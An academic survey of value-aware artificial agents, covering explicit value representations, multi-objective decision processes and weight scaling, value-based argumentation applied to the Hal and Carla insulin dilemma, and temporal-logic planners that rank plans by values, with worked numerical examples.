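# Value awareness in artificial agents: modelling human values explicitly in sequential decision-making

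## Human values, agents that act over time, and rewards with several components

A value-aware agent holds an explicit representation of human values, such as safety, fairness or comfort, and uses it to reason about what to do. Research on such agents is part of value alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems behave in line with what people care about. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that when papers defined value alignment at all, the definitions were "diverse and often shallow". Value awareness is a narrower idea, and the researchers who use the term define it fairly precisely.

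### What makes an agent value-aware

In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) call an agent value-aware when it has an explicit, operational representation of what values mean and can use it to interpret the state of its surroundings. They criticise earlier work on machine ethics, in which a programmer labelled an option or plan with the name of a value and the agent treated the name as a tag. Such an agent can prefer the plan tagged "equality" even though it has no way to tell whether a given distribution of wealth is equal.

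Montes and colleagues address this by turning each value into a goal that depends on context. Gender equality might mean equal pay and advancement for equal work in the workplace, and an even split of the chores at home. A goal can be satisfied to different degrees. For equality of wealth, an agent could compute the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, from the wealth it observes. An agent that gives equality a high priority would require a lower index to count the goal as satisfied. They apply this mainly to norms, the shared rules of a group. An agent that can score outcomes by values can also score the rules that lead to them. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

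Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, asks for more. On this definition a value-aware AI identifies and understands a human's value system, abides by it, and explains its own behaviour and that of others in terms of it. Each part of the definition gives the field one pillar of work:

- learning human values and representing them with a formal meaning;
- aligning single agents, and whole systems of agents, with those values;
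- explaining behaviour by reference to values.

An agent that represents fairness correctly but then ignores it is value-aware under the 2023 definition but not the 2025 one. Few systems could fully meet the 2025 definition because, as Osman acknowledges, research on value-based explanation "remains underdeveloped".

Designers can also get an agent to behave well without modelling values, by training it on examples of approved conduct or rewarding it whenever people approve of what it did. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, call this the implicit approach because it relies on patterns in data. The explicit approach translates values into something a program can process, such as a utility function or a set of logical formulas. Fine-tuning language models on human feedback is an example of the implicit approach. *Learning the Value Systems of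 Societies from Preferences* (2025) points out that such fine-tuning aggregates the values and preferences of many people without being explicitly based on values.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that behaviour learned by imitation can't be explained in terms of the ethical principles beneath it. For example, a driving program might copy its owner's habit of avoiding the city centre. The owner may want to save fuel, dislike traffic, or have learned to drive on the highway. If the owner then buys an electric car, a program with a separate score for fuel use can be updated by adjusting that score, but the imitating program has no such component to adjust.

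A drawback of the explicit approach is that someone has to write the representation of values or find a way to learn it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call such representations "notoriously difficult to engineer". They also do not assume that people decide by explicit scoring, and they cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that fast intuition drives most human moral judgement. They hypothesise that explicit scoring can nevertheless reproduce the decisions people reach, but they have not yet tested this in real settings.

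### Schwartz's ten values

For an account of what values are, much of this work turns to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that reach across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. The theory distinguishes ten of them by the motive each expresses:

- self-direction (independent thought and action)
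- stimulation (novelty and challenge)
- hedonism (pleasure)
- achievement (success by social standards)
- power (status and control over people and resources)
- security (safety and stability)
- conformity (restraint of impulses that might upset others)
- tradition (respect for inherited customs)
- benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself)
- universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature)

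Schwartz's ten basic values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, share a motive, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Pursuing personal success, for example, often gets in the way of helping others. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. People differ considerably in how they rank the ten, but their rankings seem to follow the same pattern of conflict and compatibility. There is weaker evidence that the ten cover every basic value. Researchers in 18 countries added survey items they thought the list had missed and found no further basic value, but they had assigned each new item to one of the ten beforehand. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the circle into 19 narrower values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*.

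Two points in the theory bear directly on artificial agents. First, Schwartz (2022) holds that almost any behaviour involves more than one value, so the trade-off among competing values guides action. Second, people pursue competing values at different times or in different settings, rather than in a single act. An agent that acts over time can do the same.

However, a program can't decide what to do from the theory alone. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a polluting factory. One person defends it because it brings jobs and prosperity to the community, and another opposes it because pollution harms the community. Both argue from the same concern for others, so the theory lacks a step that connects this abstract value to a decision about the factory.

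### Labels, groundings and value systems

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fill that gap by separating three things that are confused in everyday talk about values. A *value label* is a name, such as "sustainability". Its *grounding* is what the name means in one domain, expressed as a function that gives each option a numerical score for how well it serves the value. A *value system* is the agent's own ordering of the options, based on all the grounded values and the importance it gives each one. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a slightly weaker notion of grounding, one ranking of behaviours per value, and then considers only the rankings that a numerical reward can produce.

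With this separation, two people can agree about which of two car trips is more sustainable and still choose differently, because they care about sustainability to different degrees. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that the whole society shares one grounding and that each agent has its own value system. They find this assumption plausible in medicine, where there is some consensus on what autonomy or beneficence requires, but they admit that it can fail.

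Two groups can use the same label for a value and mean different things by it. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, since they wanted to keep out members who ask for help and never offer any. A community of volunteers supporting older people could not use that definition, because the older people would mostly ask for help and seldom volunteer. For this group, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Changing how much either group cares about fairness would not turn one meaning into the other.

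Osman and d'Inverno therefore propose replacing the flat list of values with a *value taxonomy*, a graph with a broad concept at the top, narrower interpretations of it below, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. Each node has an importance, in their example a number from −1 (opposition) to 1, and a parent's importance is the average of its children's. A group drops an interpretation by setting its importance to zero. For example, the volunteers who help older people assign 0 to both tests of reciprocity and 0.9 to the test of evenly divided work.

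To score a behaviour, the program multiplies the degree to which the behaviour satisfies each bottom property by that property's importance, then averages the results. If a community satisfies give and take to degree 0.5 with importance 1, and even division to degree 0.9 with importance 0.5, its alignment with fairness is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. The calculation uses only the bottom nodes. The upper nodes are there so that people can see the competing readings of fairness and argue about them in words.

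Everything then depends on the bottom properties, and a mistake in them is not visible at higher levels. The paper contains such a mistake in its test for give and take. A member passes if their requests divided by their offers come to *more* than 1, and the score rises with the ratio. As printed, the test rewards the greedy members whom the mothers wanted to keep out. This is surely a slip and is easy to correct, but a user who saw only the word "fairness" and its importance would never find it.

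### Acting over time

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard model for decisions in which each step affects which steps are possible later. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a drive across town as their running example. The *states* are the stretches of road the car can be on, and the *actions* are the choices of next stretch at the junction ahead. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. They depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the car got there. On a simple map, a turn always leads to the chosen road, but in general the outcome may vary, as when an illegal turn sometimes ends in a fine and sometimes goes unnoticed. The *reward* is a number assigned to each step.

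A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions, and the rewards along it add up to the *return*. For tasks with no natural end, designers shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, making the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. A drive ends, so its rewards can be added without discounting.

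In a *multi-objective* MDP (MOMDP), the reward is a vector with one number per objective. For a value-aware agent, each objective can be a value, and the vector then serves as the grounding. In the driving example, let efficiency be negative travel time and sustainability be negative fuel use. Suppose the route through the city centre has three stretches, with rewards (−0.5, −0.4), (−0.8, −1.1) and (−0.5, −0.5), which sum to a return of (−1.8, −2.0). The highway takes slightly longer but burns much less fuel, for a return of (−2.1, −1.2). The two returns come from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues; the split into stretches only illustrates the addition.

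Adding up steps in this way assumes that how well a trip serves a value is the sum of how well each step serves it. This is true for time and fuel. It is less obvious for fairness among volunteers, which depends on how a whole month's work was divided, so a single task has no fairness score of its own unless the state includes a running tally. Still, the model suits many practical problems. Osman describes work with the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona that uses a MOMDP to assess how well entire medical protocols, not just single interventions, fit values such as patient comfort.

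In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from the rewards its actions bring, the *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows a certain policy. "Value" here does not refer to human values. For example, if the reward counts only money, a state in which a fraud is about to succeed has a high value. In a multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP), the value function is a vector that may have one entry for each human value, so both senses of the word can appear in the same sentence. "Expected return" is a safer name for the reinforcement learning sense because it is less likely to be confused with human values.

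### Weighted sums, Pareto fronts and convex hulls

With a single reward, one return is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. Vectors offer no such guarantee: the city route is better on efficiency and the highway on sustainability. To choose, the agent needs some form of *scalarisation*, a way of turning the vector into one number, and the commonest is a *weighted sum*. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues imagine a driver for whom efficiency is twice as important as sustainability, and give the two values weights of 2 and 1:

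- City: 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6
- Highway: 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−1.2) = −5.4

The highway has the higher weighted sum, although the city route is better on the value that matters more to this driver. The city route is 0.3 better on time, which counts as 0.6 after weighting, but 0.8 worse on fuel. This happens because a weighted sum lets a large gain on a lesser value outweigh a small loss on a greater one. Under a *lexicographic order*, in which a lower value only breaks ties on the higher ones, the driver would take the city route however much fuel the highway saved.

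The city route becomes the best choice once efficiency weighs more than 8/3 (about 2.67) times as much as sustainability. A winding back road that scores (−3.3, −1.6) would not be best under any positive weights, because the highway beats it on both values. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, here the city route and the highway. The *convex hull* is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. Here it contains the same two routes, but it can be smaller than the front because some compromises on the front are not best under any weighted sum.

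A vector reward is useful when nobody can settle the weights on its components before planning. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that one can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number. If somebody has already chosen a weighted sum, a single number is enough, because applying the weights at every step and then adding gives the same total as adding first, and an ordinary MDP algorithm will find the best policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes situations in which choosing the weights that early is a problem. The weights may depend on prices that nobody knows yet, or they may be impossible to state, as when a committee has to decide whether a faster train line is worth a spoiled view. In both situations, the planner can compute the policies on the hull or the front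 in advance, and people can then choose among those policies instead of guessing at weights.

Separate reward components also help explain why an agent did something harmful. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has smashed a vase. With a single reward, its owner can learn only that swerving would have lowered the expected return by 3.451. With one component per objective, the owner can learn that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner may then object to the robot's prediction, because it overestimated the risk to the dog, or to its priorities, because so small a risk was worth taking. The owner could not tell these two errors apart from the single expected return.

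Training a model on a sum of rewards can raise one component while lowering others. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports on a language model trained with an equal-weight sum of rewards for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Helpfulness rose from 0.58 to 0.68, but honesty fell from 0.30 to 0.29 and truthfulness from 0.19 to 0.15. The paper's own method, which keeps the preference data for each value separate, improved all three.

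Summing the rewards does not seem to fully explain this failure. The three scores of the paper's own method add up to about 1.26, against 1.11 for the model trained on the sum. If the test scores are a fair stand-in for the training rewards, a perfect maximiser of the equal-weight sum would have chosen the more balanced result, so at least part of the failure lies in the training. Summing did, however, hide the losses in individual scores from anyone who watched only the total.

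### What a weight means

The driver's weights of 2 and 1 depend on the units of measurement as well as on what the driver cares about. If fuel were measured in a unit twice as large, every sustainability score would halve, even though the roads, the car and the driver had not changed.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability, old unit | Sum with weights 2 and 1 | Sustainability, new unit | Sum with weights 2 and 1 |
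|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −1.0 | −4.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | **−5.4** | −0.6 | −4.8 |
| Winner | | | Highway | | City |

The choice flips, and to get the old decision back, the designer has to double the weight on sustainability. The two values then have equal weights, and the driver supposedly cares about both the same. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result depends on the units of measurement. Roijers and colleagues define a weight as how much one unit of an objective contributes to the total. In their example of a mine that yields several minerals, the weights are prices per kilo, set by the market. Civility has no market price. "Efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how many minutes are worth how much fuel.

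Putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem, because the weighted totals then depend on what counts as 0 and 1. Suppose 0 is the worst available route on each value and 1 is the best. With two routes, the city scores (1, 0) and the highway (0, 1), and weights of 2 and 1 favour the city by 2 to 1. If the back road is added, its travel time of −3.3 becomes the new worst, the highway's efficiency rises to 0.8, and the highway's total becomes 2 × 0.8 + 1 = 2.6, against 2 for the city. Adding a road that no sensible driver would take has changed which of the other two is best. Value taxonomies have the same problem. To bring the ratio of requests to offers onto a fixed scale, Osman and d'Inverno need a maximum for it, and they leave that choice to each application. Having an algorithm learn the weights from people's choices does not help either, since the learned weights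 are for one particular set of scales.

We therefore need the scores to interpret a weight, and we need to know who set the scores to judge them. This raises three questions about any value-aware system. The first is how it represents values, whether as names attached to actions, numbers for each step, rules, or something else. The second is how it settles a conflict when no available action serves every value. The third is whether the representation comes from a designer, a moral theory, or the choices and judgements of the people the system is supposed to serve.

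## A diabetic without insulin: choosing an action by arguing about values

An agent can represent values without numbers, as reasons in an argument about what to do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply this approach to a case from legal philosophy in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* (2008). Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs some to stay alive. Carla, also diabetic, keeps insulin in her house, but Hal does not have permission to enter. If he takes it, Carla may die unless someone replaces it before she needs it.

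The legal scholar Jules Coleman argued that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. George Christie disagreed that Hal owes compensation. He argued that nobody should die because of poverty, so Hal could take the insulin even if he had no money, and concluded that Hal has no duty to pay even when he can. The case has since become a standard example, and *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) uses it to illustrate another system for choosing actions.

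### An argument for an action, and how to attack it

Atkinson and Bench-Capon start from a template for arguments about action, which they adapted from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. Hal could fill in its five parts like this:

1. Circumstances: Hal has no insulin.
2. Action: he should take Carla's.
3. New state: Hal has insulin and Carla has none.
4. Goal: Hal stays alive.
5. Value: life.

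The template separates the new state from the goal because an action changes many things that the person arguing for it doesn't care about. Carla's empty fridge is part of the new state but not of Hal's goal. The template also separates the goal from the value because people can want the same thing for different reasons. *States, goals and values* (2016), by the same pair, gives the example of a thirsty person in a bar, for whom a drink serves happiness, though in a more extreme situation it would serve survival. A negative version of the template justifies an action on the grounds that it avoids a state that would demote a value. This fits Hal better, since he is alive and wants to stay alive.

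An argument of this kind is presumptive, which means that it stands until someone raises an objection that its proponent can't answer. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen *critical questions* that produce such objections, and they sort them into three groups:

- Eight concern the model of the problem. Would taking the insulin have the stated result? Is it possible at all? Is the value a legitimate one?
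- Two concern the facts of the moment. Is the situation as Hal believes it to be? Will Carla do what his plan needs her to do?
- Seven concern the choice itself. Could Hal protect the same value in another way? Does the action demote some other value as a side effect? Does it rule out something better?

A person's priorities among values matter only in the last group. If one person thinks Carla has a year's supply of insulin and another thinks she has one dose, they disagree about a fact, and ranking life or property higher won't settle the disagreement.

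### The graph beneath the arguments

To produce arguments and objections systematically, a program needs a model of what can happen. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an *action-based alternating transition system*, a kind of graph that Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek introduced for situations with several agents. Each node is a state, and each arrow is a *joint action*, one choice by each agent, so the state Hal reaches can depend on what Carla does. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a function that labels each arrow with +, − or = for each value, depending on whether the step promotes the value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. Unlike a Markov decision process, the graph has no probabilities or numerical rewards.

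A state describes whether Hal and Carla each have insulin, have money and are alive. Insulin keeps a person alive in this model, so each can be in six states and the pair in 36. The values are life and freedom. Freedom is the ability to act, which a person loses by running out of money. Hal's life and freedom have separate labels from Carla's.

Suppose that Hal has money and Carla has none. Two arrows leave the starting state. If both do nothing, Hal dies, and the arrow is marked with a minus for his life. If Hal takes the insulin, both are alive for the moment and no value has gone down. From there, either both do nothing and Carla dies, with a minus for her life, or Hal replaces the insulin and both live, with a minus for Hal's freedom because his money is gone. If Carla has money, the graph has another arrow, on which she buys her own insulin and loses her freedom instead.

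### Which attacks succeed

The labels supply arguments for and against taking the insulin, and both sides may be sound. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) gives a way to decide between them. A *value-based argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments, the attacks between them, a set of values, a function that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of audiences. An audience is a ranking of the values, in effect a value system. When argument A attacks argument B, A *defeats* B for a given audience unless that audience ranks B's value above A's, so the attack also succeeds if the two values are the same or the audience has no preference between them.

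To find what an audience accepts, we delete the attacks that fail. We then accept every argument that has no remaining attacker, discard the arguments that these defeat, and repeat these two steps with whatever is left. The result is the audience's *preferred extension*, the largest set of arguments that the audience can accept together and defend. This set is unique if no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value.

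Bench-Capon applies this to Hal with two values, life and property. The necessity argument is that a person may use someone else's property to save their own life, and its value is life. The property argument, that infringing property rights is wrong, attacks it. The attack fails for an audience that puts life above property, so Hal may take the insulin, but succeeds for one that puts property above life, so he may not. The first audience still accepts the property argument, which nobody has refuted, but gives life more weight.

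The compensation argument is that Hal does not infringe Carla's rights if he pays her. It attacks the property argument, and the attack succeeds however an audience ranks the values, because both arguments are based on the value of property. Both audiences now agree that Hal may take the insulin and must pay. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* when it survives under every ranking, and *subjectively acceptable* when it survives under only some.

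The verdicts change again as Bench-Capon adds further arguments. Each row of the table keeps the arguments from the rows above it.

| Argument added | Its value | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity and property | Life; property | Take it | Don't take it |
| Compensation protects Carla's rights | Property | Take it and pay | Take it and pay |
| Nobody should die of poverty | Life | Take it, no duty to pay | Take it and pay |
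| Hal endangers Carla's life | Life | Don't take it | Take it and pay |
| Carla has plenty of insulin | Fact | Take it, no duty to pay | Take it and pay |

The third row shows what values add to Phan Minh Dung's older framework, in which every attack succeeds. In Dung's framework, the poverty argument would defeat the compensation argument, which would allow the property argument to defeat the necessity argument. Hal would then be forbidden to save himself because of an argument made on behalf of the poor. In the last row, Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, because otherwise people could reject evidence by ranking another value higher.

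In the fourth row, oddly, the audience that cares most about life forbids Hal to take the insulin, and the audience that cares most about property allows it. The same thing happens without the poverty argument, so that argument isn't the cause. The compensation argument attacks the danger argument, because Carla is in no danger if Hal replaces her insulin. But the compensation argument was labelled "property" when it was first used, so its attack fails for anyone who ranks life higher. If it were labelled "life", the attack would succeed, and Hal could take the insulin if he were able to pay.

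A year earlier, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), Bench-Capon had modelled the same dilemma with six slightly different arguments and concluded, more sensibly, that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it, whichever value ranks higher. The people and values were the same in both papers, and only the arguments and the attacks between them changed.

### Whose life, and who knows what

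The 2008 version avoids the odd result by letting the compensation argument promote both Carla's life and her freedom. It also considers the four possible starting points separately, and Hal dies in all of them if he does nothing. The verdicts below are for an audience that treats Hal and Carla alike and ranks life above freedom.

| Who has money | What follows if Hal takes the insulin | Verdict |
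|---|---|---|
| Neither | Carla dies | Don't take it |
| Only Carla | She can buy more | Take it |
| Only Hal | He pays, or Carla dies | Take it and pay |
| Both | Either can pay | Take it; paying is optional |

When neither Hal nor Carla has money, one of them will die whatever Hal does, and the framework accepts the argument for sparing Carla. This seems to come from how Atkinson and Bench-Capon drew the attacks. The argument for sparing Carla attacks the argument for saving Hal, but not the reverse, and an attack between equal values always succeeds. If the two arguments had attacked each other, the framework would have given two acceptable positions and left the choice open. That would fit better with their view that a legislator should be indifferent between the two deaths.

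Hal also can't tell whether Carla has money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore count an action as justified only if the same ranking supports it in every state he might be in. If Hal has money, he should take the insulin and pay, which is acceptable whether or not Carla has money. If he has none, no ranking that treats Hal and Carla alike determines what he should do, and they call taking the insulin morally excusable rather than correct.

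Because each value belongs to a particular person, a ranking can also express how much Hal cares about himself. A self-interested Hal ranks his own life above Carla's but any life above anyone's money, so he still pays when she can't. A selfish Hal ranks his own freedom above her life and keeps the money. The framework can therefore distinguish a preference that many people would excuse from one they would condemn, and identify the pair of values on which the two differ.

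### Reasons people can inspect

The method's main strength is that two people who reach different verdicts can look for the attack that succeeds for one and fails for the other. In their survey *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate this with a debate about speed cameras, assuming that cameras would slow drivers down and that slower driving would save lives. An audience that ranks the public budget first, then life, then civil liberties installs the cameras. An audience that ranks the budget first, then civil liberties, then life does nothing, because the cameras intrude on privacy and the alternative, educating drivers, costs too much. If life ranks above both of the others, Atkinson and Bench-Capon lean towards education, which saves lives without intruding on privacy.

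But people have to write the graph and its labels by hand, and a gap in them may go unnoticed until a program runs the model. When Alison Chorley and colleagues turned Hal's case into a simulation, they had to add a fact about whether the chemist was open, because otherwise Hal could have bought insulin. They also had to add a "critical" condition between healthy and dead, so that Carla didn't die after Hal paid her but before she reached the shop.

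The labels also come without an explanation of why an arrow promotes, say, freedom. *States, goals and values* names this as a limitation and replaces the labels with rules. For example, a step might count as promoting wealth if the agent has less than $100 before it and $100 after it. Different agents can have different rules, so they can argue about what counts as promoting a value as well as how much that value matters. This brings the method closer to a grounding, but someone still has to write the rules.

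### Degrees, norms and longer sequences

A plus or a minus doesn't show how much a value gains or loses. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that the labelling function could return a number, and they have used degrees in the Ultimatum Game. In this experiment, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Their model treats money as a matter of degree, but equality and generosity as all-or-nothing. *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2018) uses the game to study agents that make no assumptions about what others believe or prefer. With one value profile each for cooperative, trading and solitary ways of life, their predictions came very close to the offers and refusals recorded in 15 small-scale societies. Such checks against real behaviour are rare, though these results were already published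 when they built the profiles.

Even with degrees, the method has a deeper limit because the audience still ranks values. As in a lexicographic order, an argument from life beats an argument from property, however small the danger to life and however large the loss of property.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon follow the philosopher R. M. Hare in holding that moral rules come from reasoning about cases, and they test four possible laws for people in Hal's position. None of the four is both even-handed and effective from every starting point. One permits taking the insulin and requires compensation from anyone who can afford it. This law always leads to an acceptable outcome, but it makes Hal pay whenever both he and the insulin's owner have money.

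In a second simulation, the State could hand out insulin and fine people who took it without paying. Everyone survived as long as the State put its citizens' lives above its own resources. But Carla then stopped buying insulin, though she could afford it, and Hal stopped compensating her unless he put her interests first.

An agent also needs a way to follow existing norms. If "obey the moral law" is one more value, an agent that ranks money higher can ignore it. In *Taking the Long View* (2014), Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest treating a prohibition as an *undercutter*, an objection that no ranking of values can override, though they doubt that this is always desirable. One reason for doubt, from Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil, is that a norm's designers can't foresee every situation, so an agent may sometimes need to break it (summarised in Morgan and Wyner, *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning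 with Values*, 2025).

*Taking the Long View* (2014) mainly addresses a limitation of the original template, which considers only the next state. That is not enough in Hal's case, because nobody has died right after he takes the insulin and Carla's death comes one step later. The 2008 paper avoids this problem by treating "take, then compensate" as a single proposal. The 2014 paper adds new kinds of reason, based on whether an action *ensures* a condition, *prevents* it, *enables* it on the next move or *risks* losing it.

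The example is a chess player who can force a draw at once, play a safe move that keeps the draw available, or unbalance the game. A player who looks only one step ahead sees the safe move as a waste of time. Looking two steps ahead shows that it allows a win if the opponent makes a mistake, at no risk. Unbalancing the game also makes a win possible, but it risks a loss.

An agent sometimes doesn't need to look ahead, but only because its values already contain the information it would gain by doing so. In the survey, a farmer has to ferry a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river in a boat that holds one of them at a time. The farmer solves the puzzle by choosing the best-labelled action at each step. One of the farmer's values is "progress", which goes down whenever a state repeats, so the designer's knowledge that going in circles is the danger is already in the label. It's harder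 to see what the equivalent label would be in a problem that nobody has solved yet.

The method has even more trouble with chance. The survey represents it with an extra agent called Nature, whose "actions" decide how uncertain events turn out. Someone can then object that an event may turn out badly, but can't express how likely that is. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) assigns probabilities to the outcomes of Hal's dilemma. If he waits, he has a 0.4 chance of surviving each hour, and his regular delivery is two hours away, so he lives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he takes Carla's insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. The expected number of deaths is therefore 0.84 if he waits and 0.15 + 0.15 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 if he takes the insulin. These numbers don't settle whether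 Hal may put Carla at risk, but they surely matter. In an argumentation framework, the objection that Carla could die has the same force whether the probability of her death is 0.25, as here, or 0.01.

### What a review of 57 articles found

Morgan and Wyner presented their systematic review at VALE 2025, a workshop on value engineering in AI. They selected 57 articles, most of which represent values explicitly. They list 36 that treat values as symbols or objects, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon do, 12 that use functions to score a state or action, and 4 that use numbers. Some articles fall into more than one group. The search terms included "value-based argumentation", so these counts probably overstate how common the symbolic approach is across research on values and AI.

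The articles mostly agree that values are abstract principles that guide behaviour, but they are less clear about goals. Morgan and Wyner point out that an agent may plan for a goal, or it may reach a good outcome without planning for it, by picking the action that looks best at each step. They also ask whether preferences among values should stay fixed or change with the situation. *Values, Preferences, and the Root of Moral Conflict* (Morgan and Wyner, 2026) has since proposed a logical account of how values give rise to goals, and *CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues) offers an argumentation method that takes context into account.

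Complexity is the limitation mentioned most often in the 57 articles. Working out the accepted arguments is quick for an audience whose ranking of values is known. Checking whether an argument survives under every ranking, or under at least one, is much harder, because the number of rankings grows as the factorial of the number of values. Two values have 2 rankings, and Schwartz's ten have 3,628,800. Generalisability is the next most common limitation. Many frameworks have been tried only on small examples, and Morgan and Wyner call for realistic dilemmas and data that researchers could use to compare methods.

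## Planners that rank whole action sequences by values

An agent that argues only about its next action can overlook a death that comes one step later, as Hal's case showed. A planner considers whole sequences of actions before acting. In classical planning, a *state* is the list of facts true at one moment, such as "the corridor is blocked". Each *action* makes some facts true or false, and its result is certain. Given a starting state and a goal, the planner searches for a *plan*, a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

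For many purposes, any plan that reaches the goal is good enough. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022), written with robots in mind, instead compares plans by the values they satisfy.

### Values as formulas

Grandi and colleagues write each value as a formula in *linear temporal logic over finite traces* (LTLf), a language for describing sequences of states. It adds a few operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

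- *next* p: p is true one step later
- *eventually* p: p is true now or at some later step
- *always* p: p is true now and at every later step
- p *until* q: q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before that

A formula can express a rule such as "in cold weather, close an outside door immediately after opening it". Because actions are deterministic, a plan produces exactly one sequence of states from a given start, and each formula is either true or false of that sequence.

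Small mistakes in a formula can reverse a value. Logicians usually define "always p" as "not (true until not p)", but the paper's definition leaves out the second "not". Under the paper's version, a robot with the value "always not dangerous" would have to be dangerous at every step. Its worked examples use the intended meaning.

A *moral conflict* arises when no plan of any length satisfies all the agent's values. Grandi and colleagues sort values into ranked levels and compare plans in lexicographic order, because simply violating as few values as possible would treat every value alike. If the agent had to either kill someone or leave a door open, each option would violate one value, so the two would count as equally good.

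There are two ways to compare plans within a level. In the qualitative comparison, a plan is better only if it satisfies every value the other plan does and at least one more, so some pairs of plans are incomparable. The quantitative comparison counts the values each plan satisfies.

### A hospital robot with a horn

In their example, a person blocks the path of a robot delivering blood in a hospital. The robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is quick but annoying. Near the operating theatre, the horn is also dangerous. The robot's first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its desire consists of two formulas, one for reaching its destination and one for reaching it without delay.

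Grandi and colleagues compare asking with using the horn. The table adds a third plan, waiting, for illustration.

| Plan | Never dangerous | Never annoying | Arrives | Arrives without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then move | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Horn, then move | Only away from the theatre | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wait | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Both values are prohibitions, which a robot can obey by doing nothing, so they can't distinguish asking from waiting. The desire breaks the tie, and its place in the ranking depends on a setting that Grandi and colleagues call the agent's *degree of morality*. The lower the degree, the higher the desire ranks.

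| Ranking, highest first | Away from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, politeness, delivery | Ask | Ask |
| Safety, delivery, politeness | Horn | Ask |
| Delivery, safety, politeness | Horn | Horn |
| Politeness, delivery, safety | Ask | Ask |

Grandi and colleagues use the second ranking for urgent deliveries and recommend ruling out the third, so that the robot's goal can never override safety. "Degree of morality" is an odd name for this setting, because a robot that hurries blood to a patient in surgery is hardly less moral. The model has no value for the patient's life, so it has to represent the urgency as a stronger desire.

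The last row reverses the order of the two values in the urgent case, and away from the theatre the robot now asks instead of using the horn. Near the theatre, nobody is in danger even though safety ranks last, but only because the horn, the one dangerous action in the model, also annoys people. If there were a quiet but dangerous shortcut, the robot would take it under this ranking.

*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023), a follow-up by Grandi, Lorini and Parker, gives an example where reversing the order of values does more harm. A childcare robot looks after two children, Adam and Beth, and has one toy. Its values are, in order, that each child should have a toy, that nobody should take a toy from someone else, and that both children should have the same number of toys. The robot therefore gives the toy to one of the children. If the order is reversed, it keeps the toy, because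 both children then have the same number, zero. Neither order determines which child should get the toy, because the two gifts are incomparable under the qualitative comparison and tied under the quantitative one.

According to the follow-up, Grandi and colleagues prefer a ranking to numerical weights because they wanted a guarantee that many lesser values, such as politeness, could never add up to override safety.

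### Comparing plans is easy, finding the best one is hard

To compare two plans, a program works out the states each one passes through and checks every formula against them. Grandi and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time in the size of the problem. The program can briefly explain its choice by naming the highest-ranked values on which the two plans differ.

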